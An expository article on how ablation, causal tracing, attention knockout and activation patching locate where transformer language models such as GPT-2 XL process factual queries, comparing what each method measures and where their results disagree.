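# Ablating attention and MLP modules at the subject and final positions to find where a language model processes a query

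## How a query passes through a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", a good model gives the highest probability to "Seattle". To do this, the network has to work out what is being asked and then produce the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, look for where this happens by interfering with the computation. They delete ("ablate") the output of one component at one word, or replace it with an output from another run, and measure how the probability of "Seattle" changes.

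The components are attention modules and MLP modules. Most experiments target the last word of the subject ("Needle") and the last word of the prompt ("of"). The network's wiring limits what an intervention at either word can show, and some results follow from the wiring alone.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all of this work concerns decoder-only transformers, the architecture of the GPT models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2). A common word is usually one token, while rarer names are split into several, as when "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For simplicity, this section treats the running prompt as eight tokens, one per word. "Needle", the last token of the name, is at position 3, the *subject position*. "Of" is at position 8, the *final position*,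 from which the model predicts the first token of its answer.

The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 28 in GPT-J (6 billion). Every layer contains one attention module and one MLP module (short for multilayer perceptron). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as

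$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of that layer's attention module at position $i$, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP module. The starting vector $h_i^{(0)}$ encodes the token and its place in the sequence. Since each layer only adds, the vector after the last layer $L$ is a plain sum:

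$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)} \right)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each module takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later module cancels it. Deleting a module's output drops one term from the sum, so ablation is easy to define, but the result is harder to interpret because every later module then receives an altered stream and its own output changes too.

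An MLP module at position $i$ takes only the vector at that position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. An attention module, which consists of several heads, can also use vectors from other positions. For position $i$, each head scores the positions it has access to, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and computes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions.

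Attention is therefore the only module that moves information between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) build their method on this fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Without attention, the vector at "of" would depend only on that token and its place in the sequence, so the model could only predict a word that tends to follow "of". The model can rank "Seattle" first only if some attention module carries information about the Space Needle to position 8, either directly or through the words in between.

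The rule holds for standard transformers. Hybrid models such as Falcon-H1, which appears in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), also contain state-space modules. These modules carry a running state from token to token, so they provide a second route for information to move between tokens.

### The causal mask

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The causal mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later position before a head converts its scores into weights, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero.

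Causal masking prevents the vectors at the subject position from depending on any later words. In the first layer, the output at "Needle" depends only on the embeddings of "The", "Space" and "Needle". Each later layer takes in only the previous layer's vectors at those three positions, so its output at "Needle" depends on nothing else either. In every layer, the vector at "Needle" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of" or "opened to the public in the year", and no module at that position can select the city as the fact being asked for. If deleting an MLP output at "Needle" stops the model from answering "Seattle", that MLP may have helped identify the building or retrieved facts about it, including its city, but it had no access to the question.

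But when a prompt states the relation before the subject, as in "The city that is home to the Space Needle is", everything the model computes at "Needle" can depend on the relation. Ordinary English questions ("Which city is the Space Needle in?") also have this order. Earlier context, such as a few worked examples that all ask for cities, has the same effect. The mask argument doesn't cover these prompts, so the word order in each study is worth checking before relying on it. The opening example in Agarwal's *Relation Before Entity* (2026), "The capital of France is", names the relation first.

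In a decoder-only model, a token can't attend to the tokens after it, so the order of a prompt can affect accuracy. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) measured this effect on multiple-choice reading tests with 21 decoder-only models. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage before the question and options, but 54.5% with the passage at the end, about the same as with no passage. Encoder-only models, which have no causal mask, showed almost no gap (0.02 points). Ok and Lee then blocked the option tokens from attending to the passage in the passage-first ordering, which cut accuracy to 42.5%. In the passage-last ordering, repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

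The final token could attend to the passage in both orderings, but that didn't make up for the model having processed the options without the passage. Giving the model the whole prompt twice is a cruder remedy that also works. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that, with reasoning switched off, this won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. Both results come from tasks with more text than a one-line fact, so the effect sizes don't carry over to the Space Needle example.

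### Why late layers at the final position must matter

The model computes its prediction from a single vector, the one at the final position after the last layer. Two things follow by arithmetic.

If an experimenter damages the input and then restores the last layer's original output vector at the last token, the original prediction returns in full. For this reason, Meng and colleagues called the strong effects they found in the last layers at that token unsurprising.

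The other consequence is that what the last layer, $L$, adds at earlier positions such as "Needle" can't affect the answer. Attention in layer $L$ takes its input from layer $L-1$, and no later attention module can carry layer $L$'s output at "Needle" to position 8. Deleting that output therefore changes nothing. A module at "Needle" in layer $L-1$ can affect the answer only through the attention module in layer $L$.

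In any transformer whose answer depends on an earlier word, a map of which vectors matter at each layer and position must show importance moving from that word in the lower layers to the final position in the upper ones. The movement alone is therefore no evidence about how the model recalls facts. The architecture doesn't determine the depth at which the movement happens, how abrupt it is, or which modules are responsible. Attention at the final position must matter in at least one layer, because otherwise information from the earlier word could not reach that position. The MLP modules there need not matter, so finding out whether they do requires an experiment.

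### Splitting the prompt, and where the prompts come from

Studies of factual recall describe a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). Many authors call the object the attribute. The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object.

Geva and colleagues divide the tokens mechanically. "Space" and "Needle" are subject tokens, "of" is the final position even though it is part of the phrase that states the relation, and all the rest are relation tokens. The rule is easy to apply, but it counts the opening "The" as a relation token, which distorts the results. GPT-like models depend heavily on the first token, and Geva and colleagues found that cutting the final position off from it lowers the answer's probability a good deal, whatever the token is. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which studies factual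 recall in several languages, marks the relation tokens by hand instead.

Most of the prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues compiled. They took subjects, objects and hand-written sentence templates from an earlier collection called ParaRel. One template is "{} plays the sport of", where the slot holds a name such as LeBron James. They built CounterFact to test model editing, which changes a single fact inside a trained model, so every record also includes a false object. For example, an edit might make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Researchers who only want to find where a model recalls a fact use the prompts and ignore the false objects. The records cover 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects, with about 645 records per relation, which implies about 34 relations. These are single facts about named things, and Meng and colleagues note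 that they did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

Researchers also usually keep only the prompts that the model completes correctly, since there is no successful recall to trace if it doesn't produce "Seattle". Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL generate continuations, kept those that named the correct object before any other capitalised word, cut the text just before the object, and sampled 1,000 of the results. Geva and colleagues kept 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. This standard of correctness is modest, as the correct token had an average probability of 27% in the sample of 1,000. Because of the filter, the findings describe successful recall and give little insight into why recall fails, and two models in the same paper may be tested on different prompts.

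### Reading an intermediate vector as words

In its last step, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Researchers can apply the same step to a vector from the middle of the network. This technique, called the *logit lens* or vocabulary projection, produces a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position. Geva and colleagues projected the vector at the last token of "Iron Man" after layer 40 of GPT-2 and found "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark" among the top tokens.

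Lists like this are suggestive, but they are less trustworthy for earlier layers. The matrix fits the vectors of the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same feature differently, a problem that *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls representational drift. An early vector that projects to nonsense may therefore still hold the answer in a form the matrix can't decode. In some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the plain projection fails to give plausible predictions. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. A projection can also rank "Stark" high even though no later module uses it, which is a reason to intervene on the vector as well as read it.

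### Two hypothesised stages

The process may have two stages. *Query parsing* would identify the subject and the requested attribute. *Answer formation* would then make "Seattle" the most probable token at the final position. These stages are hypotheses, because nothing in the architecture marks a boundary between them.

Some authors call the first stage "semantic parsing". In linguistics, that term has the older, narrower meaning of translating a sentence into a logical form, such as located_in(Space Needle, x), that a program could run against a database. Using the term for a language model doesn't imply that the network contains any such formula.

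There is decent evidence that the relation affects the final position in earlier layers than the subject does. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024) used subject-first prompts of the form "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the final-position vectors showed no measurable effect of subject or relation in layers 0 to 3, an effect of the relation alone in layers 4 to 15, and effects of both from layer 16 on.

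They then copied the final position's activations in the lower layers from one prompt into a second prompt with a different subject and relation. When the last layer copied was between 9 and 17, the model applied the first prompt's relation to the second prompt's subject in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the relation. When they copied higher layers too, the model mostly gave the first prompt's answer.

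Agarwal found the same order in four other models, where the relation began to determine the output 10 to 16 layers before the subject did. Swapping the subject at its own token in the early layers changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, so the subject was available there all along. Word order doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Geva and colleagues split their prompts by whether the subject came first in the sentence, and subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers in both groups. The relation's effect, however, was larger and spread over more layers in the prompts where the subject came later.

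"First parse, then answer" still describes these results badly. Geva and colleagues propose three steps: the model gathers many attributes of the subject at the subject position, the relation reaches the final position, and attention there extracts the attribute that matches. In a subject-first prompt, the causal mask prevents the gathering at "Needle" from using the question. "Seattle" may already be present at position 3, among many other attributes of the building, in layers where the final position doesn't yet carry the relation. This look-up goes beyond working out what the prompt asks, but it doesn't yet make "Seattle" the most probable next token. Whether a model parses in one place and answers in another therefore depends a good deal on whether the look-up counts as parsing or answering.

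## What removing, restoring and blocking a module each measure

Every intervention in this literature overwrites something inside the model and measures the change in the output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the general form as

$$\Delta F = F(\mathrm{do}(v \leftarrow \tilde{v})) - F(v)$$

where $F$ is a number computed from the output (say, the probability of "Seattle"), $v$ is an internal vector and $\tilde{v}$ is its replacement. The "do" means that the experimenter forces the new value and then lets the rest of the model run as usual. The methods differ in what they overwrite, what they put there, and whether the run was healthy or damaged to begin with. That last choice matters a lot, because two standard methods can give opposite verdicts on the same module.

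### Removing an output

Zero ablation starts from a normal run. The experimenter picks one layer $l$ and one position $i$, sets the MLP output $m_i^{(l)}$ (or the attention output $a_i^{(l)}$) to the zero vector, and computes everything after it afresh. With $o$ for the correct answer, the effect is

$$P[o] - P_{m_i^{(l)}=0}[o]$$

A large drop shows that the answer depends on the module's output, either directly or through later modules that use it. It doesn't show which information was lost. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Zeroing a module could cause the drop by removing any of these.

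They therefore prefer activation patching, which copies in the activation from a second prompt. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while a patch between "in the city of" and "in the country of" changes the requested attribute.

Deletion and replacement can rank modules very differently. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, tested both at the final position of GPT-2 small. When they gave the first MLP's output for "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" the value from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from first place to 95th. Over 500 prompt pairs, swapping this output disturbed the prediction 2.3 times as much as zeroing it, and zero ablation ranked the module only ninth of 24. (A later section compares zero with other replacement values.)

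An ablation's effect can be measured on something other than the answer's probability. Geva and colleagues zeroed modules at the subject position, projected a later vector at that position onto the vocabulary, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This measures whether a module helps the subject's vector encode related words, not whether the answer depends on the module.

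### Restoring a clean value in a damaged run

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced, works in the other direction and needs three runs:

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
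3. In the *restored run*, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its stored clean value and lets the later computation proceed.

Writing $P_*$ for probabilities under corruption, the total effect and the indirect effect of an activation $v$ are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } v}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. This lowered the correct token's average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%, leaving under 19 percentage points for restoration to recover. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) divide the indirect effect (IE) by the total effect (TE), so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

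The indirect effect measures whether restoring one clean value is enough to recover the answer in the corrupted run. But the noise is added only to the subject, so a module that processes only the words "is in the city of" may already have its clean value in that run. Restoring it then changes nothing, even if the model can't answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds the components that distinguish the two people but misses any that only determine that the answer is a country.

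The meaning of a restoration effect also depends on whether the restored vector is a module's output or the whole residual stream. A clean $h_i^{(l)}$ contains the contributions of every earlier module at that position, so its effect can't be credited to layer $l$. Even a single component's clean output depends on earlier components, because it was computed from clean inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron recovers the answer. The circuit also needs the head, but restoring only the head doesn't recover the answer because the "Peace" embedding is still corrupted.

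*Severing* separates a residual-stream vector from the later modules that process it. Meng and colleagues restored a clean $h_i^{(l)}$ but froze the later MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{severed}} = P_{*,\;\text{clean } h_i^{(l)},\; m_i^{(l')} = m_{i*}^{(l')} \text{ for } l' > l}\,[o] - P_*[o]$$

If restoring the vector recovers the answer in the ordinary test but not in the severed one, where later MLPs at that token are frozen, those MLPs still had to process the vector. If it recovers the answer equally well in both tests, recovery doesn't depend on those MLPs. The experimenter can then freeze the attention modules instead and compare the results. Frozen modules keep adding their corrupted outputs to the stream, so part of any drop in recovery may come from wrong information rather than missing information.

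### Blocking an attention edge

Attention knockout leaves the modules in place and cuts a connection between two positions. It does so by adding entries to the causal mask, here written $M$. To stop position $r$ from attending to an earlier position $c$ in layer $l$, Geva and colleagues set

$$M_{rc}^{(l,j)} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

With $r$ at "of" and $c$ at "Needle", the final position gets nothing directly from the subject position in that layer. The weights must still sum to one, so those on the other positions increase. If a head had given 60% of its weight to "Needle", knockout multiplies its remaining weights by 2.5. Zeroing the attention module's output at "of" removes more, since it deletes what the module gathered from all positions.

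Knockout tests whether the answer depends on information passed directly along this edge in these layers. If the model still gives the answer, the information may have taken another route, for instance from "Needle" to "city" and from there to "of", or it may have crossed in an earlier layer. If the model no longer gives the answer, the edge mattered, but the experiment doesn't show what information it carried.

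*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) addresses this last problem in a transformer that produces two-digit answers. The study first masks an edge. In a second experiment, it leaves the edge open and replaces the source token's keys and values (the vectors that determine how much attention the token attracts and what it passes on) with those from another prompt. If the output changes to the other prompt's answer, the edge carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

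### When removal and restoration disagree

Suppose two modules, A and B, both help the model answer "Seattle". The probability of that answer is 0.9 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, where noise has spoiled both modules. Suppose also that an ablated module is exactly as useless as a corrupted one. The results then depend on how the model combines A and B.

| How A and B combine | Intervention on A | Probability of "Seattle" | Naive conclusion |
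|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | Ablate in the clean run | 0.9 → 0.9 | A is irrelevant |
| Either one suffices | Restore in the corrupted run | 0.1 → 0.9 | A does all the work |
| Both are needed | Ablate in the clean run | 0.9 → 0.1 | A does all the work |
| Both are needed | Restore in the corrupted run | 0.1 → 0.1 | A is irrelevant |

All four conclusions are wrong, and B would give the same results as A. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two arrangements an OR gate and an AND gate. Removing one module misses the OR gate, and restoring one misses the AND gate.

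One paper can report that ablating a module has no effect while another reports that restoring it rescues the answer, and both can be correct. Together, these results suggest that something else in the model can substitute for the module. If ablating the module does harm the answer but restoring it doesn't rescue it, this suggests that the module only works together with another component that is also damaged in the corrupted run. A module can also contribute to the answer when neither test shows an effect. If the model needs any two of three modules, ablating one leaves two working and restoring one isn't enough, so both tests show no effect for all three.

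Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn the disagreement into a number. They compare restoring a component in a corrupted run ("denoising") with copying its corrupted value into a clean run ("noising"), and define the interaction as

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restore A}} - Y_{\text{corrupt A}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where $Y$ is the chosen measure of the output. The effect of corrupting a component always equals the effect of restoring it plus INT. In the table, treating ablation as corruption, the first arrangement gives 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 and the second gives 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8. INT is zero when A's contribution simply adds to that of the rest of the model, and then the two directions agree.

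In real models, the two measures often differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads both ways. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.996). But the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task with names, where the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

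One head in GPT-2 small that copies the right name scored 2.58 when restored and 0.29 when corrupted, which looks a lot like the first row of the table. But a negative interaction doesn't identify the substitute. Three heads with negative interactions, which earlier work had labelled backups for the name-copying heads, had about the same effect whether or not those heads were ablated. Finding out which modules stand in for each other takes joint ablations. (Later modules may also change their output in response to an ablation, which is the subject of a later section.)

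Patching and ablation can disagree even in a model where the components' contributions add together. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that patching a component in such a model measures the difference between its contributions on two prompts, while ablating it measures the size of its contribution on one. Neither quantity bounds the other.

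Suppose two modules each add +1 to the score for "Seattle" over "Paris" on a Space Needle prompt and −0.5 on an Eiffel Tower prompt. The Eiffel Tower total is −1, so the model answers "Paris". Patching either module's Space Needle value into the Eiffel Tower run raises the total to +0.5 and flips the answer to "Seattle". Deleting either module instead leaves −0.5, so the answer stays "Paris", even though no module is repairing the effect of the deletion. A companion analysis, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), compared patching and deletion on a circuit in a pretrained model, and their measured effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852 in all five cases.

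The obvious remedy is to test the same components for both removal and recovery. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in automated circuit searches in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, and classify connections by which test detects them. The OR gates they found typically linked backup paths for one function, and the AND gates linked paths with different functions that were all needed. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also scores sets of heads at the final position on both removal and recovery.

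Some doubt remains even when the methods agree. *Position* (2026), which calls on interpretability papers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, warns that a patch can work through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. It also warns that an ablation may show no effect because the relevant information is spread over many components.

### Layer windows

Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP or attention output had "generally negligible effects". They took this as a sign that the decisive information builds up across layers, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. Restoring some group of ten MLP outputs usually brought the probability of the correct token close to its level in the clean run. With the best group for each prompt, that probability averaged 23.6%, against 27.0% in the clean run.

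Using a window of layers solves a different problem in each method. In restoration, it brings back modules that only work together, such as A and B in the case where both are needed. In ablation, it removes modules that could replace one another. In knockout, it blocks neighbouring layers through which the same information might pass, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

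Ten-layer windows blur the location of an effect, since each covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's layers. If only the MLP in layer 15 mattered, every window containing it would show the full effect, and the plot would have a plateau ten layers wide. Ten modestly useful layers could produce a similar bump.

Papers also label their windows differently. A point plotted at layer 10 covers layers 6 to 15 in Meng and colleagues' restorations, but layers 10 to 19 in Geva and colleagues' ablations. Two curves can therefore appear several layers apart only because of the labelling.

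Restoring a window of layers together also tends to exaggerate their effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored MLP outputs at the subject position of GPT-2 XL, both jointly and one layer at a time, and summed the single-layer effects. The joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum for windows of three, five and ten layers, and the single-layer curve had only a weak peak, at layer 15. They suggest this is because a window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, and because the layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone. They advise trying single layers first and attributing a window's effect to the whole window. That seems right, since a peak at layer 17 in windowed results is usually not enough to show that layer 17 itself matters.

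### Probability, log-probability and logit difference

A token's *logit*, $z$, is the score that the model's last step converts into a probability. Most studies report one of three measures:

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} \qquad \log P(o) \qquad \mathrm{LD} = z_o - z_{o'}$$

Here $o'$ is a chosen wrong answer, such as "Paris".

Probability is the easiest measure to understand, but the same change in logit affects it more or less depending on where it starts. If a module adds 2 to the logit of "Seattle" and changes nothing else, the probability could go from 0.1% to 0.7%, from 27% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.9%. A module can therefore look important because other modules had already raised the probability to the middle range, where it changes most. Log-probability captures the first of these changes properly, but it also flattens out once the answer is nearly certain. Neither measure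 distinguishes a module that promotes "Seattle" from one that promotes every city.

The logit difference cancels whatever raises both answers equally, and modules contribute to it roughly additively. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most, and Zhang and Nanda also recommend it. But in a run corrupted by swapping the subject for another one, the model gives the wrong answer a high probability, so any crude damage that flattens its predictions lowers the wrong answer's logit $z_{o'}$ and looks like partial recovery. Checking both logits separately guards against this mistake. The measure also requires a sensible wrong answer, which random noise doesn't supply.

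The units also differ. Geva and colleagues report the relative change in probability, so a 60% drop could mean a fall from 50% to 20%. Meng and colleagues report effects in percentage points, so a rise from 8.5% to 15% is an indirect effect of 6.5 points, or about 35% of the probability lost to the corruption.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that small choices of metric can produce very different attributions that look equally plausible, and recommends testing several sets of prompts. Zhang and Nanda found that the measured importance of the subject position depended on both the metric and the way they corrupted the prompts. They restored MLP outputs across the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL and divided the summed effect at the last subject token by that at the middle subject tokens. When they swapped the subject for another, the ratio was 4.33 for probability but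 only 1.22 for logit difference. When they added random noise instead, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens mattered more than the last one only in the final case.

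## MLP modules at the subject position

The claim that MLP modules look up facts at the subject position comes from Meng and colleagues, who ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Adding noise of three standard deviations, sampled ten times per prompt, lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

They then restored one clean residual-stream vector at a time, at every layer and position. Two regions stood out. One was the top layers at the final position, which the architecture makes inevitable. The other, which they called the *early site*, was the middle layers at the subject position. Restoring the vector there after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half of the loss. (Their appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for what seems to be the same peak, which would be only 6.5 points, so the exact height is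 uncertain.)

To find out which kind of module was responsible, they restored windows of ten MLP or ten attention modules. At the subject position, the best window of MLP modules recovered 6.6 points and attention modules recovered 1.6. The MLP window was centred on layer 17 and covered layers 13 to 22. (At the final position, attention had the larger effect.)

### How firm the early site is

Some examples differ from the average. In the sentence about Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, restoring the vectors at "Electric" did little, while restoring those at "Mitsubishi" brought the answer back. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive word was "Windows", and for the French noblewoman Madame de Montesson it was apparently "Madame". In cases like these, the look-up may happen as soon as the model has enough of the name to identify the subject, which is usually but not always at the name's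 last token.

The subject position might also stand out only because it is the last corrupted token. Meng and colleagues tested this by corrupting the token after the subject as well. The effects shrank somewhat, but the peak stayed at the last token of the subject. They also found the peak with two other kinds of noise, and in models from GPT-2 medium to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the early MLP site in two more recent models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also sorted the facts by the model's confidence in the correct answer. In LLaMA-3, recovery at this site peaked at 73% of the loss for the third of facts with the lowest confidence and 86% for the third with the highest. The peak occurred at the same place in both groups.

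The method of corruption matters more than any of this. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts in which one subject could replace another, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and restored five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak was barely visible when they swapped subjects, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation in ways that a swapped name doesn't, though they don't call the noise results illusory. The 6.6 points are therefore best treated as specific to noise. The MLP modules probably do matter at this position, but how much is less certain than the original plots suggest.

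### What happens when the later MLPs are frozen

Meng and colleagues used the severing test to find out whether the effect of a clean vector at the subject position depends on the later MLPs there. Freezing those MLPs removed the effect of clean vectors from the lowest layers, but clean vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs, with the transition at around layer 18. Freezing the attention modules instead produced no such transition.

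So after a few layers, the vector at "Needle" may identify the Space Needle well enough for later MLPs to use, but it doesn't yet help the final position much. After the middle layers it does, and the MLPs above those layers add little that affects the answer. This is better evidence that the MLPs matter than the 6.6 points alone, because it shows that the benefit of an early clean vector depends on them.

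Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the test on 17 models with 100 facts each. They severed the layers in which a module's restoration effects were most concentrated. Severing the MLPs reduced the average indirect effect by 70% in GPT-2 XL, 89% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 84% in both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model distilled from a Qwen model. (The Qwen models differ in how much early attention contributes at this position, which the next section covers.)

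Severing the MLPs doesn't show what they do with the vector. They could be retrieving facts about the building, or they could still be working out which building it is by combining "Space" and "Needle" into a single entity. Freezing them would harm the answer just as much in either case.

### The storage hypothesis

Meng and colleagues hypothesised that each MLP module in the middle layers takes in a vector identifying the subject and retrieves stored properties of it. In their account, the modules' outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the final position.

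The structure of an MLP makes this plausible. With the normalisation step left out, its output at position $i$ is

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{\text{proj}}\, k, \qquad k = \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{fc}}\,(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The first matrix turns the incoming vector into a pattern of neuron activations, $k$. The second turns that pattern into the output. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a *linear associative memory*, an old idea in which one matrix stores many pairs of vectors so that multiplying it by a stored key $k$ gives approximately the matching value $v$. Here the key would stand for the Space Needle and the value for what the model has learned about it, including "Seattle".

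"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesizes that middle-layer MLP weights store the fact and that the model uses those weights at the last token of the subject. The paper also conjectures that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. Causal tracing can't establish that the weights store the fact, because it overwrites only activations. The paper tests that claim by editing the weights. A later section covers whether tracing predicts where such edits work.

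### Cancelling the modules in a healthy run

Geva and colleagues also studied the subject position, but they left the prompt intact, removed modules, and examined what the vector there still encoded.

They needed a number for "what the vector encodes", and they built one, the *attributes rate*, from Wikipedia and the vocabulary projection:

1. They searched English Wikipedia for the subject's name with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, and took the top 100 paragraphs. They kept those that contained the exact name in the text or title, about 58 per subject for the GPT-2 sample.
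2. They split these paragraphs into tokens and dropped duplicates, common words and anything shorter than three characters. This left a set $A_s$ of about 1,150 tokens that plausibly have something to do with subject $s$.
3. They projected the vector at the subject position onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens, $T$.
4. The attributes rate is the share of those 50 tokens that appear in the Wikipedia set:

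$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

In the unaltered model, this rate rises through the layers to nearly 50% at the subject position, and in the middle and upper layers it is well above the rate at the other positions tested. For example, at layer 25 of GPT-2, the top tokens for the name of the hockey player Mark Messier included "Jr", "Sr" and "Clarence", which suggest a person but don't identify him. By layer 35, they included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

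Little of this comes from the token embeddings. Averaging the embeddings of a subject's tokens gives a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2, and the best single token averages only 19.3%. Geva and colleagues call the process that adds the rest *subject enrichment*.

To find its source, they used zero ablation over a window of layers, which they call *sublayer knockout*. They set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers, starting at layer $l$, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of 48. They repeated this for different values of $l$, then did the same for attention modules.

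Cancelling the early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention lowered it by less than 30%. If the intact rate is 50%, cancelling the MLPs would leave about 6%, not far above the 4.1% for the averaged embeddings, and cancelling attention would leave more than 35%. Reading the vector at other layers gave similar results, as did repeating the experiment in GPT-J.

Some of the rise in the curve could come from the projection itself, which suits late layers better than early ones. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole trend. The knockout comparison avoids the problem because the intact and damaged vectors both come from layer 40, so a poor fit in early layers can't produce the difference between them.

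The earliest window includes the model's first MLP module. Zhang and Nanda point out that this module strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task, so part of the fall in that window may have little to do with facts. The experiment is also ambiguous in the same way as severing. If early MLPs are needed to recognise "Mark Messier" as one person, removing them would prevent "NHL" from appearing later, even if other modules supply it.

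Geva and colleagues found some direct evidence for retrieval. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its second matrix, and they projected the most heavily weighted columns onto the vocabulary. While GPT-2 processed "Leonard Bernstein", one of these columns in layer 4 promoted "violin", "rehearsal" and "opera". For "United Launch Alliance", a rocket company, a column in layer 1 promoted "jet", "aircraft" and "rockets". In these examples, related knowledge seems to enter the residual stream very early, but Geva and colleagues found the examples by hand and did not measure how common they are.

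### What the 88% measures

The 88% is a fall in the number of related words in the top 50, not in accuracy or the probability of the answer. That number can change while the answer stays the same.

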